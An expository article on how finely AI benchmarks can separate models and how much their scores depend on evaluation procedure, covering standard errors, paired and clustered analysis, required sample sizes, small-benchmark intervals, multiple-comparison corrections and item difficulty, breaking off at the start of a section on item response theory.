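# Resolution and Robustness of AI Evaluations: How Finely They Separate Models and How Far Scores Depend on Procedure

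## What resolution and procedural robustness mean

An AI evaluation gives an AI model a set of tasks and turns its outputs into a score. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, leaderboards use them to rank models, and companies and regulators use them in decisions about safety. The score depends on both the model and how the evaluator ran the test. Two properties of the test limit what a reader can conclude from the score. Resolution is the smallest true difference between two models that the test can reliably detect. Procedural robustness is how little the test's scores and rankings change when evaluators run it in other reasonable ways.

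Even a simple test leaves the evaluator many choices. GPQA Diamond consists of 198 graduate-level science questions, each with four possible answers. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, now considers GPQA clearly saturated, meaning the best models score too close together for it to separate them. It is still a good example because its format is simple and everyone uses the same questions and answers. Epoch AI looked at how four widely used software libraries present the questions to a model and found the following defaults.

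| Library | Text around the question | System message | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| lm-evaluation-harness (EleutherAI) | Opens with "What is the correct answer to this question:" and closes with "Let's think step by step:" | None | 0.0 for models behind an API |
| simple-evals (OpenAI) | Opens with an instruction to think step by step and to end on a line of the form "Answer: $LETTER" | Varies by model; none for reasoning models | 0.5 |
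| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Question and options first, then a request to give the final answer as A, B, C or D | None | 1.0 from the command line |
| openbench (Groq) | Same wording as simple-evals, but without the instruction to think step by step | "You are a helpful assistant." | 0.5 |

A system message is a standing instruction given to the model before the question, and temperature controls how random its choice of words is. Two of the libraries, simple-evals and openbench, share most of their wording, and they also share the system message for some older OpenAI models. Still, anyone who reports a model's "GPQA Diamond score" has chosen the settings in one row of this table, or settings not listed in it. For its own published results, Epoch AI uses an empty system message and the default temperature of the model's API.

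### One question on its way to a ranking

To test a model on one chemistry question from the set, the harness (the software that runs the test) inserts the question and its options into the prompt template, which is the fixed text and layout around every item. It then sends the prompt, the sampling settings and a cap on output length to the model, usually through an API, the interface by which one program calls another over the internet. The company running the API may be the model's developer or a third party that hosts a copy of the model. Epoch AI found that some hosts cut off output well below the maximum length they advertise, so a model that reasons at length may never reach its answer.

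The model writes its output one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and normally draws each token from a probability distribution. Sending the same prompt again can therefore produce different reasoning and a different answer letter.

The harness then extracts the model's answer. For GPQA Diamond, it typically uses a regular expression to search the output for a pattern such as "Answer:" followed by a letter. It compares that letter with the answer key and records a 1 or a 0. If the model instead ends with "so option C is right", a correct answer scores 0 unless the evaluator has allowed for that phrasing. Coding benchmarks instead run the model's program against a suite of tests, and a second language model often judges open-ended answers.

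The harness averages the ones and zeros over all items and any repeated runs. Someone then compares the average with another model's. A wrong letter, a truncated output and an answer that the pattern missed are all scored zero, so the comparison can't distinguish between them.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, calls the choices along this route the evaluation protocol in its guidance for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The protocol covers which items to include, how to format prompts, how to query the model and how to score its responses.

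### The uncertainty of an average

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, so its mean score is 0.80. The variance is the average squared distance of the item scores from that mean. Eighty scores are 0.2 above the mean and twenty are 0.8 below it, so the variance is (80 × 0.04 + 20 × 0.64) / 100 = 0.16. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, 0.4.

The standard error is the typical distance between an estimated score and the value that unlimited data would give. For a simple average over independent items, it is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of items, here 0.4 / √100 = 0.04, or four percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, here from roughly 72% to 88%. If the evaluator repeatedly drew new sets of 100 similar questions and computed an interval from each,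 about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true success rate. Halving the standard error requires four times as many questions.

For a model that scores 77% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, the same arithmetic gives a standard error of 3.0 points and an interval from about 71% to 83%. That is wide for a test whose results are reported to a tenth of a point. Many papers give no interval. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of research on evaluation and safety, cites a review of 445 benchmark articles in which 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

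Which sources of uncertainty the interval should include depends on the claim. The US standards agency NIST, in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, the model's performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, its performance on the wider population of similar questions. The calculation above treats the questions as a sample, so it suits generalized accuracy. It overstates the uncertainty in benchmark accuracy, because the questions are fixed and the only noise comes from the model's answers to the same question varying between runs. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Most leaderboard readers probably want to know about generalized accuracy, since they would use a model on questions beyond the 198 in the benchmark.

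### Resolution

In the third edition of its international vocabulary of metrology, the science of measurement, the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) defines resolution as the smallest change in the measured quantity that "causes a perceptible change in the corresponding indication". It defines a related term, discrimination threshold, as the largest change that produces no detectable change in the indication.

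"Perceptible" needs a more careful definition for an AI evaluation than for a kitchen scale. One run of GPQA Diamond can register a change of one question, about half a percentage point, but chance alone moves the score by several times that much. The definition of resolution for evaluations therefore includes the word "reliably". To put a number on resolution, an evaluator must set how often the test may report a false difference and how often it must detect a real one (its power).

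*PolyRoute* (2026), a twelve-language benchmark for routing decisions with 322 test items, reports that the smallest difference it can resolve among its top five fine-tuned systems is 3.6 points, at a false-alarm rate of 1% and a power of 80%. The largest gap between any two of the five is 2.8 points, so the benchmark cannot settle their order. Larger and better-known leaderboards have the same problem. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) found that four of the nine pairs of adjacent models in the top ten of MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, were too close for the benchmark to separate at conventional error rates.

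A benchmark's resolution depends on noise and on the value of the quantity being measured, as JCGM notes resolution can. The dependence on value comes from the difficulty of the items. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) treats a benchmark as a finite set of points on a scale of difficulty. If no items fall within some range of the scale, a model can improve on tasks in that range without its score changing, and in the worst case no number of repeated runs will reveal the improvement. So a benchmark may separate middling models well but strong ones poorly.

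### Procedural robustness

Analytical chemists use "robustness" in nearly the sense needed here. ICH Q14, a guideline the European Medicines Agency publishes for laboratories that develop tests of medicines, defines a procedure's robustness as its capacity to meet the expected performance criteria in normal use. Laboratories test it by deliberately varying the procedure's parameters. For methods that separate a mixture into its components, the companion guideline ICH Q2 lists parameters such as flow rate, temperature and the acidity of the solvent. The counterparts in an AI evaluation are the template, the temperature setting, the extraction pattern and the judge.

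The analogy is limited because a chemist can check a procedure against a reference material of known purity, but there is no reference model whose true ability is known. A chemist also sets performance criteria beforehand and can establish how far each parameter may vary while the procedure still meets them. AI evaluation has hardly any agreed ranges of this kind. NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

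The definition of procedural robustness therefore depends heavily on the word "reasonable", and what is reasonable depends on the purpose of the evaluation. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the scoring criteria and graders should always be the same for every model under comparison. Prompts and settings don't always have to be. An evaluator who wants to know what each model can do at its best may need a different prompt for each, because a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about its ability. If the purpose is to compare models under identical conditions, changing the prompt for only one of them would spoil the comparison.

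Epoch AI ran a small robustness test of this kind on GPQA Diamond, using different prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences were not statistically significant, and scores varied about as much when the implementation stayed the same. The settings may still matter, because the resolution of a 198-question test is so coarse that an effect of a few points in either direction could easily be lost in the noise.

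### Repeating a procedure and changing it

The chemists' vocabulary also separates kinds of variation that AI papers often lump together. The ICH Q2 guideline from the EMA uses "repeatability" for agreement between measurements under the same operating conditions over a short time. "Intermediate precision" covers variation within one laboratory across different days, analysts or equipment, and "reproducibility" is agreement between laboratories. All three concern how closely results agree when people follow the prescribed procedure, whereas robustness concerns what happens to the results when someone deliberately changes it.

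An evaluator tests repeatability by running the same harness twice in an afternoon with the same settings and host. Running it again a month later on other machines tests intermediate precision. A second organisation tests reproducibility by working from the full written protocol. If that organisation has only the benchmark's name and writes its own template, it has changed the procedure, and any difference between the two scores mixes noise with the effect of the new template.

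Repeating a measurement takes some care. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science points out that setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee identical outputs, because the way a provider batches requests can still alter them. Identical outputs, meanwhile, may be stored copies rather than fresh measurements. In *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026), language models judged other models' outputs three times, and at first 99.8% of the repeat measurements were byte-for-byte identical. The gateway that carried the requests was returning saved responses, which made the judges look almost perfectly consistent.

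### Shifts and reorderings

Some changes of procedure move every model's score by the same amount. Suppose model A scores 80% and model B 76% under one template, and a stricter template brings them to 75% and 71%. Both have lost five points and A still leads by four. Under yet another template A scores 74% and B 77%, and the ranking has turned over. Write the score of model *m* under procedure *p* as

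$$Y_{mp} = \mu + a_m + b_p + c_{mp} + \text{noise},$$

where μ is the overall average, *a* is the model's own contribution, *b* is the effect that the procedure has on all models alike, and *c* is the model-by-procedure interaction, the extra help or harm that this procedure brings to this model. Subtract B's score from A's and *b* cancels:

$$Y_{Ap} - Y_{Bp} = (a_A - a_B) + (c_{Ap} - c_{Bp}) + \text{noise}.$$

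Only the interaction can distort the comparison. It may merely widen or narrow a gap, or it may be large enough to reverse it.

Adding more questions does not remove the interaction. Anand showed this for judges, using a model of the same form. The variance that arises because particular judges favour particular systems shrinks as the number of judges grows, but it does not depend on the number of items. The same algebra applies to any procedural choice that an evaluator makes once and holds fixed, including a template. A very large benchmark can therefore rank A above B under one template and B above A under another, with a tiny standard error in both cases.

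A shift that changes every model's score equally doesn't affect their ranking, but it matters when scores are compared with a fixed threshold. For example, a stricter template that lowers scores by five points can move a model from one side of a safety threshold to the other. Regulators could plausibly use scores this way. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measurement to Meaning* that Article 51 of the EU's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk.

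### What belongs to the test and what belongs to the model

Changing the answer-format instruction from "end with a line that begins 'Answer:'" to "reply with a single letter" changes the procedure, because the questions stay the same and the evaluator could have used either instruction for the whole benchmark. Adding a typo to a question changes the task itself. A resulting drop in the score reflects the model's own robustness to messy input, which is a separate subject with its own literature.

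A change is procedural if it affects only how the harness handles the items, not the items themselves. A misspelling in the template that surrounds every question is procedural, and so is the order of the four answer options, as long as that order carries no meaning. Paraphrasing the questions changes the items, although studies of "prompt sensitivity" sometimes vary the questions and instructions together, and the two effects then have to be separated. Variation between identical runs is both a property of the system being tested and a source of noise. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, discusses reliability as something to measure in AI agents, and an agent that succeeds only every other time is indeed a worse product for customers. The same inconsistency also widens the interval around the agent's score.

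A precise and stable test can still measure the wrong thing. A model might get the same score on a set of mathematics olympiad problems under every template, but that score would still be weak evidence of human-level reasoning, which also takes common sense and adaptability. Salaudeen and colleagues treat this as a question of validity, the degree to which evidence and theory support people's interpretation of a score.

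## How small a gap a benchmark can detect

Even a benchmark that measures the right skill may have too few questions to show which of two models has more of it. The arithmetic here concerns generalized accuracy, so it treats the questions as a random sample from a very large, unseen population, an assumption *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) states explicitly. Real benchmarks instead use questions that people write or collect from exams and code repositories. The population is therefore hypothetical, and the error bars are only as reliable as the assumption that other questions of the same kind could have been used instead.

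### From one score to a difference

Write a model's score on item *i* as $s_i = x_i + \epsilon_i$. Here $x_i$ is the score the model would average on that item over many attempts, and $\epsilon_i$ is the luck of one attempt, with variance $\sigma_i^2$. Over *n* independent items the standard error of the mean score is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \mathrm{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{n}}.$$

Sampling several answers per item shrinks only the second term. When the model attempts each item once and is marked right or wrong, the two terms add up to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's accuracy.

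Two models that score 65% and 60% on 1,000 items have standard errors of 1.51 and 1.55 points. A reader who has only these published figures can combine the standard errors as $\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2 + \mathrm{SE}_B^2}$, which gives a standard error of 2.16 points for the difference and a 95% interval from 0.8 to 9.2 points.

That calculation treats the models as if they had sat different exams. If they answered the same items, a hard item probably pulled both scores down, and subtracting one score from the other removes its effect. A paired analysis therefore works with the difference on each item, $d_i = s_{A,i} - s_{B,i}$, whose variance is

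$$\sigma_d^2 = \mathrm{Var}(s_A) + \mathrm{Var}(s_B) - 2\rho\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(s_A)\,\mathrm{Var}(s_B)},$$

where ρ is the correlation between the two models' item scores. The standard error of the gap is $\sigma_d/\sqrt{n}$. With ρ = 0.30 it falls to 1.81 points in this example, and the interval narrows to between 1.5 and 8.5 points. The gain comes from agreement about which items are hard. The luck of individual answers is independent between models and doesn't cancel.

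When answers are marked right or wrong, only the items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong can show which model is better. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of systems that answer questions about videos, compares two versions of a system that differed in the evidence supplied to the model. The two versions disagreed on 2.5% to 7.5% of questions. With the same number of questions, a 3.0-point gain between these versions was more informative than a 3.5-point gain from a change in frame selection, which altered many more answers.

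*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models across many benchmarks. The standard error of a paired difference was usually about equal to the standard error of one model's score, whereas the standard error of an unpaired difference is 1.41 times as large. For two models of similar accuracy, this implies a correlation of about 0.5 between their scores on individual questions. Wang gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Near 50% accuracy, an observed gap must be at least 11 points to be significant at the 5% level in an unpaired comparison, and at least 8 points in a paired one. If the evaluator also averages many answers per problem, the paired comparison needs a gap of only 2 to 4 points.

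Kotawala finds almost the same correlation using a different method. On 40 pairs of models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models with downloadable weights, the unpaired calculation needed a median of 2.15 times as many items as the paired one, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.53. This factor measures the gain over an ordinary unpaired calculation. Kotawala wrongly calls Miller's sample-size formula unpaired and presents the result as an improvement on it. Miller states in the power section that the formula assumes a paired analysis, and its variance term subtracts twice the covariance between the models.

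### How many items a comparison needs

A test at the 5% level declares a difference when the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. Suppose the true gap is exactly 1.96 standard errors. The observed gap then falls above the line about half the time and below it the other half, so the power is only 50%. To raise the power to 80%, the true gap must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond the line. The minimum detectable difference is therefore 2.80 standard errors:

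$$\delta_{\min} = \frac{2.80\,\sigma_d}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad\text{or, turned round,}\qquad n = \frac{7.85\,\sigma_d^2}{\delta^2}.$$

For the models at 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.30, the variances of the item scores are 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275 and 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24. The variance of the difference is 0.4675 − 2 × 0.30 × 0.2337 = 0.3273. The comparison therefore requires 7.85 × 0.3273 / 0.05², or about 1,028 items. The models' scores would differ on about 340 of those items, with only the better model correct on roughly 195 and only the worse one correct on 144. An unpaired comparison would require about 1,470 items.

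Someone who has only a calculator for unpaired comparisons can easily get the number of items wrong. In the same example, Kotawala shows that a standard formula for proportions gives 736 items, and multiplying by 1 − ρ to adjust for pairing gives 515. That is half the correct number, because the formula counts the variance of only one model, while the difference contains the noise of both.

The table applies the formula to pairs of models whose accuracies lie on either side of 50%, which is where right-or-wrong scores are noisiest.

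| True gap | Items needed, ρ = 0 | Items needed, ρ = 0.5 | Items needed, ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,570 | 780 | 160 |
| 2 points | 9,800 | 4,900 | 980 |
| 1 point | 39,200 | 19,600 | 3,900 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many items. The correlation between two models' results on the same items matters nearly as much, so the smallest gap a benchmark can detect can vary considerably with the models compared. A benchmark may detect a two-point gap between successive versions of a model, which fail on mostly the same items, but not between models from two companies, whose failures overlap less.

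Miller suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions, based on an example that needs 969 to detect a three-point gap. The example miscalculates the variance of the difference between two models' scores as 1/9. Each model's item scores have variance 1/12 and the correlation between them is 0.5, so Miller's formula gives 1/12, which lowers the requirement to 727 questions. But the example also assumes that the evaluator knows each model's exact probability of answering each question correctly. If each model instead gives one right-or-wrong answer per question, the same formula gives about 3,600 questions. A thousand questions is reasonable for detecting gaps of about five points, but too few for the one- and two-point gaps that often separate adjacent models on a leaderboard.

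### Questions that share a source

All of this counts each item as an independent draw. Many benchmarks ask several questions about one passage, translate one problem into several languages, or take many tasks from one code repository. A model that misreads the passage may get all its questions wrong together, and then they hold less information than their number suggests. A clustered standard error takes this into account by adding up the deviations from the overall mean within each group before squaring them:

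$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{g} D_g^2}, \qquad D_g = \sum_{i \in g} (s_i - \bar s).$$

Here $D_g$ is the total deviation of the question scores in group *g* from the overall mean. If scores within a group tend to lie on the same side of that mean, their deviations add up instead of cancelling, and the standard error grows. If the scores are identical within each group, each group counts as a single observation.

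Miller computed clustered and naive standard errors for Anthropic models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points and the naive one 0.44, so the naive figure would give a confidence interval about a third of the proper width. The two were 1.62 and 0.86 on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. They were closer on RACE-H, another reading test, at 0.51 and 0.46.

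Grouping multiplies the variance by a factor that survey statisticians call the design effect, $1 + (m-1)\rho_c$, where *m* is the number of items per group and $\rho_c$ is the correlation between items in the same group. Miller's MGSM figures imply a design effect of about 3.5, so the 2,500 questions gave as much precision as roughly 700 independent ones.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested the formula on a small mathematics model's results on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems generated by filling fixed question patterns with different details. Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems and measured how much the score varied. The standard deviation across draws was 2.7 points with one problem from each of 100 patterns, and 9.2 points with ten problems from each of ten patterns. In the second case, ordinary 95% intervals were about as wide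 as in the first but contained the true score only 51% of the time. The design effect, estimated from other questions, predicted an increase by a factor of 2.8, but the measured factor was 3.5. Most of the shortfall disappeared once Qiu allowed for the limited number of patterns available to draw from.

Where a task comes from matters less for software tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 real programming issues from 12 repositories, the repository accounted for about 3% of the variance in a typical system's results. Drawing 40 tasks from two repositories instead of at random raised the standard deviation of the score from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

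Clustered standard errors also need a fair number of groups. When Qiu resampled whole groups, a method closely related to the clustered formula, the nominal 95% intervals covered the true score 85% of the time with ten patterns, 53% with two repositories and never with one, because a single repository gives no information about how much repositories differ. To correct this, Qiu estimated the within-group correlation from earlier results on the same kind of benchmark and widened the ordinary interval accordingly, which raised coverage to between 93% and 98%.

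To compare two models, the analyst applies the clustered formula to the differences between their scores on each question. If a passage is equally hard for both models, its difficulty cancels out, so grouping questions by passage matters only to the extent that some passages favour one model.

### The resolution ratio

Kotawala defines the resolution ratio for a displayed gap as $q = N/N^*$, where $N$ is the number of items in the benchmark and $N^*$ is the number needed to detect a gap of that size with 80% power. A pair with $q$ below 1 is "unresolved". Comparing five models of seven to eight billion parameters on each of four Open LLM Leaderboard tasks gives 40 pairs, of which 11 were unresolved. These were all seven pairs with gaps of two points or less and four of the ten with gaps between two and five points. Every gap above five points was resolved. On MMLU-Pro, four of nine neighbouring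 pairs were unresolved, as mentioned earlier, even though the benchmark has 12,032 items.

Unresolved does not mean statistically insignificant, as four of Kotawala's pairs show.

| Pair | Gap (points) | Items only one model got right | p-value | Items available | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B, HellaSwag | 0.46 | 295 and 249 | 0.049 | 10,042 | 20,255 |
| Ranks 8 and 9, MMLU-Pro | 0.86 | 787 and 684 | 0.007 | 12,032 | 13,086 |
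| Ranks 5 and 6, MMLU-Pro | 1.88 | 1,680 and 1,454 | 0.00005 | 12,032 | 5,787 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B, Winogrande | 0.08 | 121 and 120 | 0.95 | 1,267 | 2,396,624 |

A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the models were truly equal. On HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, the pair in the top row has p = 0.049, just below the conventional limit of 0.05, though an exact version of the test gives 0.054. Power is the probability that a repeat of the comparison would give a significant result. If the true gap were 0.46 points, a fresh set of 10,042 similar items would produce a significant result only about half the time. That is why the resolution ratio is close to one half even though the result is nominally significant. The pair at ranks 8 and 9 is also unresolved, but its p-value of 0.007 is fairly strong evidence of a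 difference on items of this kind.

Statisticians have long objected to computing power from the observed gap. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, proved that this "observed power" is a fixed function of the p-value, so it adds nothing to the p-value. It is about 50% when p equals 0.05 and falls as p rises. Higher observed power therefore goes with stronger evidence of an effect. Researchers had drawn the opposite conclusion, treating a non-significant result with high observed power as evidence that there was no effect.

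Kotawala concedes that the resolution ratio for a single pair is the squared test statistic divided by 7.85, so it contains no information beyond the p-value. Kotawala defends the ratio as a description of the benchmark's design, not a test of whether the ranking is true. That defence works as long as readers treat the ratio that way, but the Winogrande row shows how fragile the number is. The two models differed by a single item, so the "requirement" of 2.4 million items mostly reflects division by a number close to zero.

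The difficulty goes away if the evaluator fixes the gap of interest beforehand, say two points because a smaller improvement wouldn't justify switching models. Power at that gap is a property of the design. As Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) points out, a power calculation made after data collection is not automatically invalid. Hoenig and Heisey recommend using the confidence interval to interpret a finished comparison. For the HellaSwag pair, it runs from about zero to 0.9 points. The better model, whichever it is, is therefore better by less than a point, which is precise enough for many purposes.

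Accounting for clustering among items can leave two models unresolved even when the gap between them looks large enough. When Kotawala grouped the MMLU-Pro items by their 14 subjects, the number of unresolved neighbouring pairs rose from four to six out of nine. The models at ranks 4 and 5 are 6.6 points apart, and 433 items would be enough to separate them if the items were independent. Their gap depended so heavily on particular subjects that the requirement rose to 13,621. Whether this correction is right depends on the claim. If the claim concerns only MMLU-Pro's fixed mix of subjects, the subjects are not a random draw, and the figure that assumes independent items is closer to the truth. If the claim concerns general knowledge, including subjects MMLU-Pro doesn't cover, Kotawala's count of six is more appropriate. Qiu demonstrated the difference on MATH-500, a set of competition problems.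 The design effect seemed to fit well when the mix of subjects and difficulty levels varied between draws, but the clustering problem disappeared when the mix was held constant.

### Benchmarks with a few dozen tasks

Agent benchmarks are expensive to run, and many have fewer than 100 tasks. At that size, an exact test is safer than the normal approximation. If two models are equally good, each disagreement between them is like a fair coin toss. The probability that all *m* disagreements favour the same model is $2 \times (1/2)^m$, which is 0.063 for five disagreements and 0.031 for six. A comparison therefore needs at least six disagreements to be significant at the 5% level, so the smallest gap that can be significant on a benchmark of *n* tasks is 6/*n*.

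Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, applied this to seven benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which publishes full records of agent runs. They also used simulations to estimate the true gap that each benchmark would detect 80% of the time, given how often its agents disagree.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Exact-test floor (points) | Gap detected with 80% power (points) | Pairs not separated | The same after correction for many tests |
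|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 48 | 12.5 | 20.7 | 36.9% | 40.1% |
| USACO | 307 | 2.0 | 6.6 | 21.0% | 21.9% |
| SciCode | 65 | 9.2 | 12.2 | 97.7% | 100% |
| CORE-Bench | 45 | 13.3 | 24.9 | 58.7% | 67.5% |
| GAIA | 165 | 3.6 | 13.3 | 31.1% | 32.4% |
| TAU-bench Airline | 50 | 12.0 | 30.2 | 68.1% | 79.8% |
| AssistantBench | 33 | 18.2 | 22.8 | 100% | 100% |

The floor is the best case, in which the worse agent never succeeds on a task that the better one fails. Real agents succeed on different tasks, so the smallest gap a benchmark can reliably detect is larger than the floor, and on USACO and GAIA it is more than three times the floor. On AssistantBench the floor is 18.2 points, but the best and worst agents are only 15.2 points apart, so no pair could have passed the test.

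Whether a benchmark can detect a gap may affect how much a buyer spends. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, the leading run cost $170.78. A run costing $34.16 scored 14.6 points lower, but this difference of seven tasks was too small for the data to separate the two. Failing to find a difference does not show that the agents are equally good. Srinivasan and Menzies tested for near-equality by checking whether a 90% interval for the difference lay entirely within ten points of zero. Only 4.8% of pairs on this benchmark met that standard. For most of the others, the data could not rule out a difference large enough to matter.

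The number of items needed to detect a gap depends heavily on the pattern of disagreement. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) tested controllers for AI agents on benchmarks of 60 tasks each. At that size, a controller that truly turned 5% of tasks from failures into successes, and none from successes into failures, would have reached significance about 7.9% of the time. A benchmark of 157 tasks would be enough to detect it with 80% power. Detecting the same five-point gap between the models at 65% and 60% accuracy takes 1,028 items, because they disagree on a third of the items and each gets some right that the other gets wrong.

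Small samples also make the confidence interval around a single score unreliable. The usual interval of plus or minus 1.96 standard errors relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent scores follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that evaluators should not use this interval for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items. It fails most plainly on a perfect score. A model that answers 20 of 20 questions correctly has an estimated standard error of zero, so its interval runs from 100% to 100%. At 19 of 20, the upper limit is about 105%.

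Bowyer and colleagues used simulations to test how often the intervals fail in general. They drew 100 true success rates evenly between 0 and 1, generated 200 sets of results for each rate at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. The nominal 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time at 100 items and less often at smaller sizes. The bootstrap, a common fallback that resamples the observed items many times, also fell short. In further simulations with grouped questions and with paired models, clustered and paired versions of the standard formula also failed when there were few items.

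Two replacements for a single score are easy to compute. The Wilson interval keeps every true rate that the observed score doesn't contradict, and it uses the standard error which that rate would produce instead of the one estimated from the data:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

For 20 successes in 20 items, the interval runs from 84% to 100%. The Bayesian alternative starts by treating all success rates as equally likely. After *S* successes in *n* items, the plausible rates follow a Beta(1 + *S*, 1 + *n* − *S*) distribution, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. Its lower end for 20 out of 20 is also 84%. Having a usable interval for a perfect score matters a great deal when testing for very rare harmful outputs, because such tests usually find none.

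Researchers disagree about how many items a benchmark needs before the normal approximation is reliable. Wang considers it sound above about 100 items, and Miller relies on it for large benchmarks. Bowyer and colleagues decline to name a cut-off, because the answer depends on the data. Coverage of 92.5% instead of 95% at 100 items is only a modest error, much less serious than ignoring clusters on DROP. The main simulations somewhat favored the Bayesian intervals, because the true rates came from exactly the distribution that the method assumes. But when Bowyer and colleagues reran the tests with mismatched assumptions, the Bayesian coverage generally remained no worse than that of the standard formula. Since the better intervals take only a line of code, there is little reason not to use them on any small benchmark.

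### Comparing many models

A 5% false-alarm rate applies to each test separately. If the two models in each of 40 pairs were truly equal, testing every pair at the 5% level would produce two false differences on average. Comparing every pair among ten models takes 45 tests, and among twenty models it takes 190.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 40 tests, the observed gap must exceed 3.23 standard errors instead of 1.96, and the number of items needed for 80% power rises by a factor of 2.11. Kotawala found that the correction raised the number of unresolved pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard from 11 to 14. Holm's method gives the same protection and loses less power. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) explains that it tests the comparisons from strongest evidence to weakest and relaxes the threshold each time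 one passes. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, used for the corrected column in the table of agent benchmarks, is less strict. It limits the expected share of false findings among the differences declared. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, it left 40.1% of pairs unseparated, compared with 62.6% under Bonferroni.

Readers of a leaderboard usually care more about a model's rank than about how it compares with any one other model. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, turn pairwise tests into an interval for the rank. They test each pair in both directions, which makes *M*(*M* − 1) tests for *M* models, and apply Holm's correction. If 3 of 20 models are significantly better than a given model and 11 are significantly worse, its true rank lies between 4th and 9th. In their simulations with some models tied, intervals from bootstrapping the ranks, a seemingly easier method,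 contained the true ranks only 66% of the time, against 98% for intervals from the corrected tests. This is a serious defect because near-ties are common at the top of a leaderboard.

The guarantee a rank interval gives also depends on how the reader chose the model. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) distinguishes marginal coverage, where each model's interval contains its true rank 95% of the time, from simultaneous coverage, where all the intervals contain the true ranks together 95% of the time. Marginal coverage is enough for a developer who looks up one model chosen in advance. Someone who scans the table and picks the leader needs the wider simultaneous intervals, because a model is more likely to be on top if noise has raised its score.

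The number of items needed grows much more slowly than the number of models compared. *Rank Confidence Sequences* analyses 395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, and comparing every pair in both directions takes 155,630 one-directional tests. A Bonferroni correction for all of them would multiply the items needed by only about 4.3. Even so, few benchmarks have four times as many items as they need to detect the gaps between models ranked next to each other.

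Public leaderboards keep adding results, and people check them continually. A test designed for a single check loses its 5% guarantee if someone can check after every update and declare a winner as soon as a result crosses the threshold. "Anytime-valid" methods keep the guarantee at every check by setting a stricter threshold. For the MMLU-Pro top ten, Kotawala estimates that the stricter threshold requires 2.15 times as many items and leaves five of the nine neighbouring pairs unresolved.

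## Item difficulty, saturation and faulty items

Only items that one model passes and the other fails help to rank the two, so the number of useful items in a benchmark depends on the models being compared. A benchmark that separated last year's models well may hardly separate this year's.

Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, used the answers of twelve models to count the useful items in IndiaFinBench, a set of 406 questions on Indian financial regulation. All twelve models were right on 143 questions and all were wrong on 5, so these 148 questions (36.5%) did not affect the models' order. An item that *k* of the twelve models answer correctly separates *k*(12 − *k*) of the 66 possible pairs, which is 36 pairs when six models succeed and 11 when only one fails. A third of the questions accounted for 68.9% of all separations.

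It is hard to tell in advance which items these will be. The annotator had labelled each question easy, medium or hard by the number of reasoning steps it needed, but accuracy fell steadily from easy to hard for only three of the twelve models. Unanimous items still have some use, since they show that every model meets some basic standard and may separate other models later.

### The item-response curve

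Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, places models and items on one scale. A model has an ability θ, and an item has a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a*. The probability that the model answers the item correctly is

$$P(\theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}.$$

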